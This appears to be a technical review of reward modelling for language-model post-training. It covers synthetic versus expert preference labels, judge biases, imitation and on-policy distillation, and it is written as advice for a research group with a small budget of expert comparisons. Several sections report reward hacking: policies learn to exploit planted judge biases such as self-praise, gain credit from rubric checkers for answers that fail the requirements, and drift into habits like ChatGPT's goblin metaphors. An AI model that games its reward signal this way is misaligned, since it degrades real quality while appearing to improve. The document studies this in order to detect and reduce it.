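1. The 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT served as the "gold" standard, and its scores counted as the truth.
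2. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one with the higher gold score.
3. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs.
4. They optimised a policy against a proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score closely followed

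$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak comes at about 1,400 samples. If a slightly worse reward model has $b = 0.25$, it comes at about 150 samples and is a fifth lower. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

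Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

More training data for the reward model raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, though $a$ and $b$ didn't vary simply with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times didn't help, but collecting four times as many did. The research group's 500 comparisons are well below 2,000. Current language models have learned more before this training, so they may need fewer comparisons, but Ye and Benton also found that too little data made a reward model worse.

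### What later work has changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing rule for how the gold score scales with the amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

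They explain this by saying that optimising a response resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly with $m$. Developers learn only about the responses their comparisons cover, so the number of comparisons limits how many draws they can usefully choose among. Ignoring constants, going from 500 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

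Under the same theory, the KL divergence that developers allow during optimisation should grow with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so 300,000 comparisons justify about twice as much divergence as 500. The rule held for best-of-N and for an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing samples, but the researchers didn't train any policies or use human labels.

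They also tested noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's preference. The same rule still fitted well, because random errors average out over many comparisons. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation has persisted across model sizes and training methods, including DPO.

In both sets of experiments, the model that served as the ground truth also supplied the labels, so the proxies were wrong only because they were small or had too little data. A reward model trained on synthetic labels can also be wrong because the experts don't share its labeller's preferences, even if it has learned those preferences correctly. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out this kind of error.

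### Noise and bias

Lambert's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* gives a rule of thumb from early debates about AI feedback: human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise is random error that varies between labels, and bias is error in a consistent direction.

Suppose plan A is really 2 points better than plan B, and B is longer. An expert's estimate of the difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The strong model's random error is only 2 points, but it always gives the longer plan 3 points too many. The table shows the average estimate of A's lead, with its standard error:

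| Labels averaged | Experts | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 ± 10 | −1 ± 2 |
| 25 | 2 ± 2 | −1 ± 0.4 |
| 400 | 2 ± 0.5 | −1 ± 0.1 |

With $n$ labels, the average squared error of the estimate is $100/n$ for the experts and $9 + 4/n$ for the strong model. One synthetic label is therefore worth about eight expert labels, but a million synthetic labels are worth only about eleven, because an error of 9 remains however many are added. Past that point, more synthetic labels only make a wrong estimate look more certain, while more expert labels keep bringing it closer to the truth. Synthetic labels are therefore useful early on, when trusted feedback is scarce, but poorly suited to final refinement.

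The rule of thumb exaggerates the contrast, because people have biases too. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured a bias towards longer responses of 12.9% for people and 17.3% for model judges.

### Biases of model judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest of the recent tests, used about 541,000 judgments from 21 language models. An unbiased judge should pick the first of two responses about half the time when the order varies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of half, GPT-5.4 was 8 points away, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away and Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were also extremely consistent when they judged the same pair again, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have thought them reliable.

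Order can matter even more on other material. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory answers on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset.

Position bias is the easiest to deal with. If the group shows each pair in random order, the bias becomes noise, because a Bradley-Terry reward model scores each plan separately and can't learn which one came first. Length and style are properties of the plan itself, so the reward model can learn to reward them.

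The evidence that judges favour longer responses is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their judges, whereas work from 2023 had reported a large effect. But *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested judges in several languages, found that when people called a pair a tie and the judge chose a winner, it chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. A small length bias may rarely change the verdict when one response is clearly better, but it can decide near-ties, which are common in reinforcement learning because it compares several attempts by the same policy at the same prompt.

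Judges also tend to prefer their own outputs, but it is unclear how much of this is bias. A stronger model's answers may be better. On hard questions a judge may also be unsure, and some of its guesses will favour its own answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate by Roytburg and colleagues that such uncertainty accounts for about 90% of measured self-preference. However, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that work similarly to them. If the group's strong model prefers its own style, reinforcement learning will push the policy towards that style, much as finetuning on the strong model's plans would.

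### How optimisation enlarges a bias

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the starting policy's plans claims to have addressed every possible objection. The claim doesn't make a plan any better, but the reward model scores plans containing it 3 points too high. The table shows how common the claim becomes if the plans are otherwise alike. The reinforcement learning rows use the $e^{r/\beta}$ formula for the ideal policy, where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker KL penalty.

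| Training | Plans with the empty claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Finetuning on plans where 1 in 1,000 has the claim | about 0.1% |
| Finetuning on the best of four plans | up to 0.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 1$ | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 0.5$ | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 0.3$ | 96% |

A finetuned model repeats an error about as often as the error appears in its training examples, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare error common because every plan that contains the error gets the same undeserved reward.

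Reinforcement learning can also produce errors that were in none of the training examples. Suppose all the training plans have between one and three control groups, and the plans with more groups are better. The reward model might learn that more is always better and give its highest score to a plan with thirty. Gao and colleagues think failures like this, on unfamiliar text, cause most of the fall in the gold score. If the proxy's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall.

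Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by adding known biases to a model judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction-following and health questions. In each run, the judge added 0.5 to the score of any response with one chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. Policies learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. The table shows their scores on separate benchmarks:

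| Feature the judge rewarded | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Blessings | not exploited | 43.2 |
| A set format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Every exploited bias led to a lower score than training without it, and four of the six left the policy worse than before training. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It usually began sooner when good answers already tended to have the rewarded feature, because training on the unbiased part of the reward also made the feature more common. By that reasoning, a bias towards longer plans is dangerous in a judge of research plans, since thorough plans tend to be longer.

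The bonus was large and artificial, but OpenAI created a similar problem by accident when a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality favoured metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes removing the reward signal and filtering creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. If a model's outputs are used to train later models, those models can learn by imitation a habit that reinforcement learning made common.

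### Why scarce judgments hide the problem

Poor reasoning in a research plan is harder to spot than goblins, and the group doesn't have the resources to collect the judgments that would reveal it.

Reward hacking can't be detected from the reward alone. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of requirements. They compared a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used three frontier models as a reference panel. On medical questions, the share of requirements newly marked as met by the weak checker but rejected by all three panel members rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

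On a separate health benchmark, the policy trained with the weak checker scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Its training reward was still at or near its peak at the end of training. Many of the checker's mistakes would be easy to make when grading research plans. For example, it accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part requirement.

A test before training can miss the bias too. If 1 in 1,000 of the starting policy's plans has the empty claim, 75 comparisons between pairs of its plans have only a 14% chance of including one. The group could test more plans with another language model, but that model may share the bias. Wang and colleagues tested policies that had exploited a bias on a general chat benchmark with a model judge, and some of the policies' scores fell little or not at all. The researchers suspect the judge favoured the same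 features.

*Rubric Dropout* recommends watching for a widening gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. A constant difference in strictness can't make the gap widen. But if both judges overvalue length, their scores can rise together as the plans get longer and worse.

Experts would notice a decline, but measuring a small one takes many comparisons. To estimate the policy's win rate to within 5 percentage points, the group would need about 385 comparisons, or nearly 290 hours of expert time. That single measurement would use more than three-quarters of its budget.

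### What the remedies cost in expert judgments

Applying a KL penalty requires no expert judgments, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, and didn't raise the gold score at a given KL divergence. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. Choosing when to stop usually does require expert judgments, and each of the group's planned checks uses 75 of them.

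Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no scores from the panel. The policy writes answers with the list of requirements in its prompt, and they measure how much less likely the policy is to produce the same answers without the list. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the requirements unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

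This signal can't reveal what the list leaves out. Even with the strong checker, judges who used the list preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that the KL penalty also fails when a reward model's errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. If the policy writes a certain plan once in a million attempts and the reward model scores it a million points too high, making that plan ten times as common adds 9 points to the average reward but barely changes the KL divergence.

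Developers can discourage such extreme scores during reward model training. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to recognise the true continuation of a passage of web text, with a penalty on large scores. In one comparison, best-of-N improved results by 5.4 percentage points with the penalty and 2.8 without it. The penalty needs no expert judgments, but it doesn't reduce bias in the ranking of the plans.

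Developers can train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the lowest. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that this reduced over-optimisation, especially when the models came from separate pretraining runs, but didn't eliminate it, because all the models made some of the same errors. An ensemble needs no extra expert judgments, but if every member learns from the same strong model's labels, they will all tend to learn its biases. Using labels from several unrelated models would help only where their biases differ.

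**Fresh labels on current outputs.** Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning. Splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds should raise the final gold score by

$$b\,d \ln k$$

Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four, which requires two extra batches of labels instead of one. The researchers didn't test this prediction, but Ye and Benton's results also support updating the reward model.

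Each round uses up part of the budget if experts supply the labels. Labels from the strong model take no expert time and correct the reward model's errors on unfamiliar plans, but they repeat the strong model's biases.

To clean the preference data, the group should look for features that the strong model overvalues, such as length. If experts compare 100 randomly chosen pairs of plans, the group could estimate how often they choose the longer plan to within about 10 percentage points. If experts choose the longer plan 55% of the time and the strong model chooses it 75% of the time on the same pairs, the group could remove some of the pairs in which the longer plan won. It shouldn't balance the data at 50%, because longer plans may be slightly better. This method works only for biases the group has thought to check.

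**Held-out expert judgments** are the most expensive remedy, and the only one here that can reveal a bias shared by all the models. The experts' comments can reveal a problem long before the win rate does, provided the experts recognise it as a fault. If they read 75 of the current policy's plans, a fault that affects 4% of plans has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If the empty claim has spread to 29% of plans, they will see it about 22 times.

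These judgments can't double as the final test if the group has already used them to choose a checkpoint or retrain the reward model.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Removing a reward model's errors doesn't guarantee a good policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks responses correctly. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If four plans score 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the ranking may be perfect, but differences this small do little to train the policy to produce one plan over another.

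The researchers measure this separation by the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the minimum time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is.

They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using an existing reward model as the truth and putting all the scores on a common scale. The table shows some of the reward models:

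| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| The true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Correct ranking, scores close together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

A perfectly accurate reward model with closely spaced scores raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, imperfect reward models stopped helping sooner than accurate ones and could make the policy worse. Accurate ones also achieved the same true reward with a smaller change to the policy.

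For a group with few expert judgments, slow training is a smaller problem than training towards the wrong goal, because slow training uses more computing power but no more expert time. The result still affects how the group should make its synthetic data, because a reward model trained on sound plans and obviously sabotaged ones may score all the policy's ordinary plans about the same. Labelling pairs of the policy's own plans should separate them better, as it did in these experiments. The best reward model also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for all of them.

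The group can measure the spread of scores without experts by sampling several plans for each goal and scoring them. It would first need to put the candidate reward models on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten would increase the variance a hundredfold without separating the plans any better.

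## When imitating a stronger model works better

Finetuning the policy on the strong model's plans avoids these problems because there is no reward model for the policy to exploit. If the strong model already writes plans experts like, a reward model may add little.

### Finetuning on GPT-4's answers

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether a strong model is more useful for writing example answers or for judging other models' answers. They noticed that developers had usually finetuned a policy on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preferences from the more capable GPT-4, so any improvement in the preference stage could have come from switching to a better model.

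To check, they took about 46,000 prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations and trained several open models in three ways:

1. Finetune on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
2. Finetune on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then run DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%.
3. Finetune on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 test instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Training on GPT-4's preferences raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most of the models, but finetuning on GPT-4's answers did as well or better for all of them. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the preferences, the preference stage added almost nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

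The test should have favoured preference training, because GPT-4 judged the final answers with the same instructions it had used to label the training pairs.

However, these experiments used DPO, so they had no separate reward model. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues trained one on GPT-4's preferences and used it for reinforcement learning on Mistral 7B. The reward model picked the preferred answer in 84% of held-out pairs, but reinforcement learning raised the win rate by at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO. Finetuning on GPT-4's answers also did far better than reinforcement learning. They suspect that a limited computing budget held reinforcement learning back, so this is weak evidence about training reward models on synthetic data.

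The experiment also used old models. GPT-4 was the March 2023 version, and much stronger open models have replaced the ones it was used to train. A more important limitation for the research group is that GPT-4 was the teacher, critic and final judge, so the experiment had no stand-in for an expert who might disagree with it.

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, whereas a language model may need more computing power to compare two long answers than to write one, because it has to read both.

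### A problem with 100 possible answers

To explain their result, Sharma and colleagues simulated a bandit problem, in which a policy chooses one action and receives a reward for it. There were 100 actions, ranked from worst to best. The teacher usually chose actions near the 80th percentile and the policy chose actions near the 40th. The simulation compared two ways to improve the policy:

- **Imitation:** sample 500,000 of the teacher's actions and finetune on them.
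- **Preferences:** sample 500,000 pairs of the policy's own actions, label each pair using the true reward, fit a Bradley-Terry reward model, and compute the ideal policy for that model with $\beta = 0.1$.

Preference training improved the policy, but imitation earned a higher average reward. The preference labels were plentiful and came from the true reward, but covered only actions the policy already took.

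Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose the policy's choices follow a normal distribution centred on action 40, with a standard deviation of 8, and each step up the ranking adds 0.02 to the reward. Action 80 is five standard deviations above the centre, so a million samples would probably include nothing better. The ideal policy multiplies each action's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which moves the centre up by

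$$\frac{8^2 \times 0.02}{\beta} = \frac{1.28}{0.1} \approx 13 \text{ actions,}$$

to about action 53. To reach action 80, the developers would have to lower $\beta$ to about 0.03. The policy would then depend on the reward model's scores for actions that were in almost none of its training pairs, and those are the scores most likely to be wrong.

The result would change if the policy sometimes chose actions above the 80th percentile. The reward model could then learn that those actions are better, and reinforcement learning could make them common. Imitation would still leave the policy at around the teacher's level.

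The bandit doesn't fully explain the results with real models. In those experiments, Sharma and colleagues paired an answer from the teacher with one from the policy, because they found that this worked better than comparing two of the policy's answers. The training data therefore included answers the policy wouldn't have written. The base model also seems to have mattered. When the researchers swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, each model's win rate stayed within 3 points of its usual value, and Mistral remained more than 20 points ahead.

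### What newer experiments add

More recent work confirms that the teacher's quality matters. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) describes finetuning a model separately on three teachers' answers to the same prompts. The strongest teacher produced the best model and the weakest produced the worst.

Imitation stops helping once the policy is as good as its teacher, but comparisons can still help. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained two Llama models on pairs of answers that weaker models had written. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks:

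| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Finetuning on the better answer in each pair | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Finetuning lowered the models' performance towards that of the weaker ones. DPO improved them slightly, because a pair of answers indicates a direction of improvement even if both are poor. In a simpler test, a model that normally wrote about six bold headings per response learned to prefer responses with three headings to those with two. It then wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Finetuning on the three-heading responses instead reduced the number to 4.4. Training on comparisons can therefore move a policy beyond its training examples, but also much further than intended.

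Geng and colleagues then built a full preference dataset by assuming that a 3-billion-parameter model's answers were better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The model trained on this data matched Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose preference labels from GPT-4o had cost about $10,000.

Pairs like these can teach the wrong lesson. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that two fixed models also differ in style. If the larger model uses some feature in a fraction $p_1$ of its answers and the smaller one in a fraction $p_2$, a scorer that looks only at that feature picks the "better" answer with probability

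$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_1 - p_2|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, counting bullet points picks the larger model's answer 70% of the time. More data doesn't help, since every pair has the same bias. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, judged pairs of answers from many models raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while pairs from two fixed models lowered it by 0.1 on average.

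Two other projects tested preference training after finetuning on a strong teacher. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) reports that a second round of finetuning left small models performing worse than a single round did, whereas methods that compared a teacher's answer with the small model's own attempts improved them. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) says that DPO at first made the model less accurate than it had been after finetuning, and improved it only after the developers turned off part of the training procedure.

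Sharma and colleagues' result therefore seems to depend on the teacher being much better than the policy. Copying the teacher is then the quickest way to improve, but once the policy has caught up, further copying doesn't help and can make it worse.

### Having the teacher grade every token

Even when the teacher is excellent, finetuning on its text trains the policy to continue the teacher's words, while in use the policy has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, the training data has no examples of how to recover, and errors can build up over a long output.

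On-policy distillation avoids this by having the teacher grade the policy's own text. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The policy writes a response.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability that it would have given to each token. It doesn't write anything.
3. Each token earns credit according to how the two probabilities compare.
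4. Reinforcement learning makes tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely.

The credit has the same form as in SDPO, with the teacher in place of the policy that has read the feedback:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the policy is planning a school study and writes that it will compare schools that "volunteered" with the rest. If the policy gave that word a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the credit is $\ln(0.02/0.6)$, or about −3.4. The next few words follow from the mistake, so both models give them similar probabilities and their credit is close to zero. In a real example from Thinking Machines, a policy was asked about ice cubes in a frying pan and treated the question as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the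 tokens that started the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable by then.

The savings in computing power can be large. Thinking Machines cites results from the team behind the Qwen3 models, who compared two ways of improving an already finetuned model on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuned starting model | 55.0% | not reported |
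| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

The company also ran its own test, starting with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 60% after finetuning on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. By extrapolation, ordinary finetuning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. Distillation used about a ninth of the computing power if the finetuning data already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher had to generate it.

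In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model on maths with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the same level in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for the teacher, and used 50 to 100 times less computing power, not counting what was used to train the teacher. The teacher had to learn a good way to solve the problems through reinforcement learning before distillation could pass it on.

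### What a reward model can still add

On-policy distillation has most of the advantages of reward models described in the earlier sections. It grades what the policy currently writes, so the feedback doesn't go out of date. It also grades every token, so a plan of 1,300 tokens gets 1,300 grades. It doesn't need step labels, completions or preference pairs.

The reward is also harder to exploit when imitating a stronger model. It is in effect the teacher's log probability, and the policy that maximises it (with an entropy term) is an exact copy of the teacher. Stronger optimisation therefore moves the policy closer to the teacher rather than towards strange text that scores well. Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable", in the sense that the policy can only do well by writing what the teacher would probably write.

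The method's main limitation is that the group's 500 judgments have no effect on training, so if the experts dislike something about the teacher's plans, the policy will learn to do it anyway. The method also requires the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide for text they didn't generate. Its simplest form also requires both models to split text into tokens the same way.

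A capable model can still be poor at scoring another model's text. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with several teachers. The most capable teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, was the least effective. A similarly trained teacher with 1.7 billion parameters worked better. When the policy's text is very unlike the teacher's, the teacher's probabilities may mostly reflect differences in style.

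The research group might try to get around the limitation by putting its experts' comments in the teacher's prompt. *More Informed Teachers, Less Reliable Supervision* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In its experiments on answering questions from retrieved documents, a teacher given the evidence and the answer in its prompt scored 93.1%, but the model it taught reached only 40.9%. In a comparison using a 32-billion-parameter teacher, distillation reached at most 60.9%, while finetuning on the correct answers reached 74.8%. When the right answers are known and short, plain finetuning can beat both alternatives.

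A teacher's probabilities can also conflict with a trusted reward. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that if the policy finds a correct solution that the teacher would rarely write, distillation makes that solution less likely. Its method learns from the teacher only when the teacher and the reward agree, so it keeps correct attempts to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the policy does, and wrong attempts to which the teacher gives a lower one.

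Combining a reward with imitation of a teacher may work better than using either alone. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares several methods on programming problems, starting from a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 44.5%. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 52.8% and on-policy distillation raised it to 53.1%. Adding the two objectives together gave 52.2%. The best method scored 56.0%, using the reward to judge whether an attempt was good and the teacher to assign credit to individual tokens. Distillation can therefore supply the feedback within an output that a sparse reward lacks, while the reward still defines the goal.

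### Experiments that favour learning from reward

Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model helped when both methods learned from the same preference pairs. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, asked whether it also helps when the only data is demonstrations. Their method makes its own comparisons:

1. The policy writes its own response to each prompt in the demonstration data.
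2. A reward model learns to score the demonstration above the policy's response.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy against the reward model.

One argument for training a reward model on the data is that it changes the policy less than finetuning does. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely at first, and the data contains only the third. Finetuning to the optimum gives that response a probability of 1. If the reward model scores it 2 points higher than the others and the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy gives it a probability of 0.79 and each of the others 0.11. Those other responses may also be good.

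The researchers tested this on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with a 1-billion-parameter reward model, using 10,000 responses about helpfulness and harmlessness. The policy scored higher than one finetuned on the same responses, but the scores came from a reward model that the researchers had also used to pick the training data.

For larger tests, Li and colleagues used a simpler version that works like DPO and has no separate reward model. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 59.5% to 61.0%. SPIN, the earlier imitation method that Swamy and colleagues analysed, scored almost exactly the same. Li and colleagues compared both results with the starting model, not with further finetuning, because earlier evidence indicated that more finetuning would make the model worse. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model, their best result was 37.7%, against 37.3% for ordinary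 finetuning. The benefit seems real but small, and it mostly supports contrasting demonstrations with the policy's own attempts.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data RL*, report much larger differences. Their method starts with only a description of the task:

1. GPT-4o writes questions and answers based on the description and relevant passages from sources such as Wikipedia. It answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct.
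2. The policy attempts the questions. GPT-4o writes harder versions of those it gets right and easier versions of those it gets wrong.
3. The system keeps 500 questions that the policy can solve occasionally but not reliably.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on them, rewarding answers that match GPT-4o's.

The reward comes from checking answers, so there is no learned reward model. The table shows accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter policy on school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), logical reasoning (LogiQA), medical exams (MedQA) and clinical notes (MedNLI):

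| Training | GSM8K | MATH | LogiQA | MedQA | MedNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 63.0% | 42.5% | 53.0% | 72.5% |
| Finetuning, 500 human examples | 74.5% | 70.0% | 44.5% | 57.3% | 75.4% |
| Finetuning, all human examples | 89.1% | 71.1% | 53.2% | 60.2% | 85.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 human examples | 91.2% | 71.0% | 53.3% | 64.4% | 88.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 synthetic examples | 91.7% | 71.7% | 53.4% | 61.9% | 85.1% |

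With 500 human examples, reinforcement learning beat finetuning on every test, by 1 to 17 points. Reinforcement learning with 500 synthetic examples worked about as well as finetuning on thousands of human ones. But Guo and colleagues didn't finetune the policy on the synthetic examples, so they didn't compare the two methods on the same synthetic data. Reinforcement learning also used many attempts at each question, whereas finetuning used one solution. Hou and colleagues found that much of this kind of performance gap disappears when finetuning uses as many solutions per question as reinforcement learning uses attempts.

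A policy can also outperform the model that generated its training data. When a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model replaced GPT-4o as the data generator, a policy trained on its data scored 89.8% on GSM8K, compared with 88.8% for the generator itself. Majority voting probably helped, since it makes the answers used for checking more accurate than a typical single answer.

Reinforcement learning didn't improve the reasoning of the base Llama 3.2 3B model with either human or synthetic questions, but it did improve the instruction-tuned version. Guo and colleagues suggest that the base model rarely checked its work or went back to correct a mistake, so there was little useful behaviour to reward.

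Setlur and colleagues' work on incorrect maths solutions comes closer to comparing the two uses of the same synthetic data, and its results also favour judging the policy's own attempts. But like Guo and colleagues, they could check every answer. None of these experiments shows that training with a reward model built from synthetic preferences beats imitating the same strong model on a task like writing research plans.

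### Choosing between them

Four conditions explain most of these results, and the research group can check each of them.

Imitation needs a teacher model whose outputs are good enough to copy. The group's strong model meets this requirement because it writes better plans than the untrained policy. If the policy were the most capable model available, finetuning it on a weaker model's plans would probably make it worse, as it did for Geng and colleagues' Llama models.

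Imitation works better when the policy rarely produces good outputs itself, because a reward model can only select from what the policy writes. Suppose experts would give the policy's plans an average score of 40, with a standard deviation of 10, and the strong model's plans an average of 60. A perfect judge would have to choose the best of about 27 of the policy's plans to match an average plan from the strong model. If the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with the experts' scores, it would need roughly 20,000. If the policy's average were 50 instead, those numbers would fall to 4 and 27. Reinforcement learning can improve the policy in stages, so it doesn't need to find such a plan in a single batch, but the reward model must stay accurate throughout. When the difference in ability is large, training should start with imitation.

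Whether a research plan is easier to judge than to write depends on the quality being judged. If the strong model rates plans higher for including a pilot study but seldom includes one in its own, a reward model trained on those ratings could teach the policy to include one, which finetuning on the strong model's plans wouldn't.

The most important condition for the group is **whether trusted feedback disagrees with the strong model**. If the group's reward model learns only from the strong model's labels, Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that finetuning on the strong model's plans could do just as well. Adding the expert corrections could make the reward model worth training.

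The group can estimate the disagreement from the 75 expert comparisons it has already set aside for choosing a reward model, since one of the candidates is the strong model's plain grading. If that grading matches the experts 90% of the time, they have little to correct, although the strong model might still judge better than it writes. If it matches 60% of the time, imitation would probably leave out much of what the experts want. The group should also check how often two experts agree, because if they agree only 65% of the time, even an excellent judge would look inaccurate.

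The answers for research plans are mixed. The group should probably finetune on the strong model's plans first, then use a reward model to teach the policy what the experts want that those plans lack.

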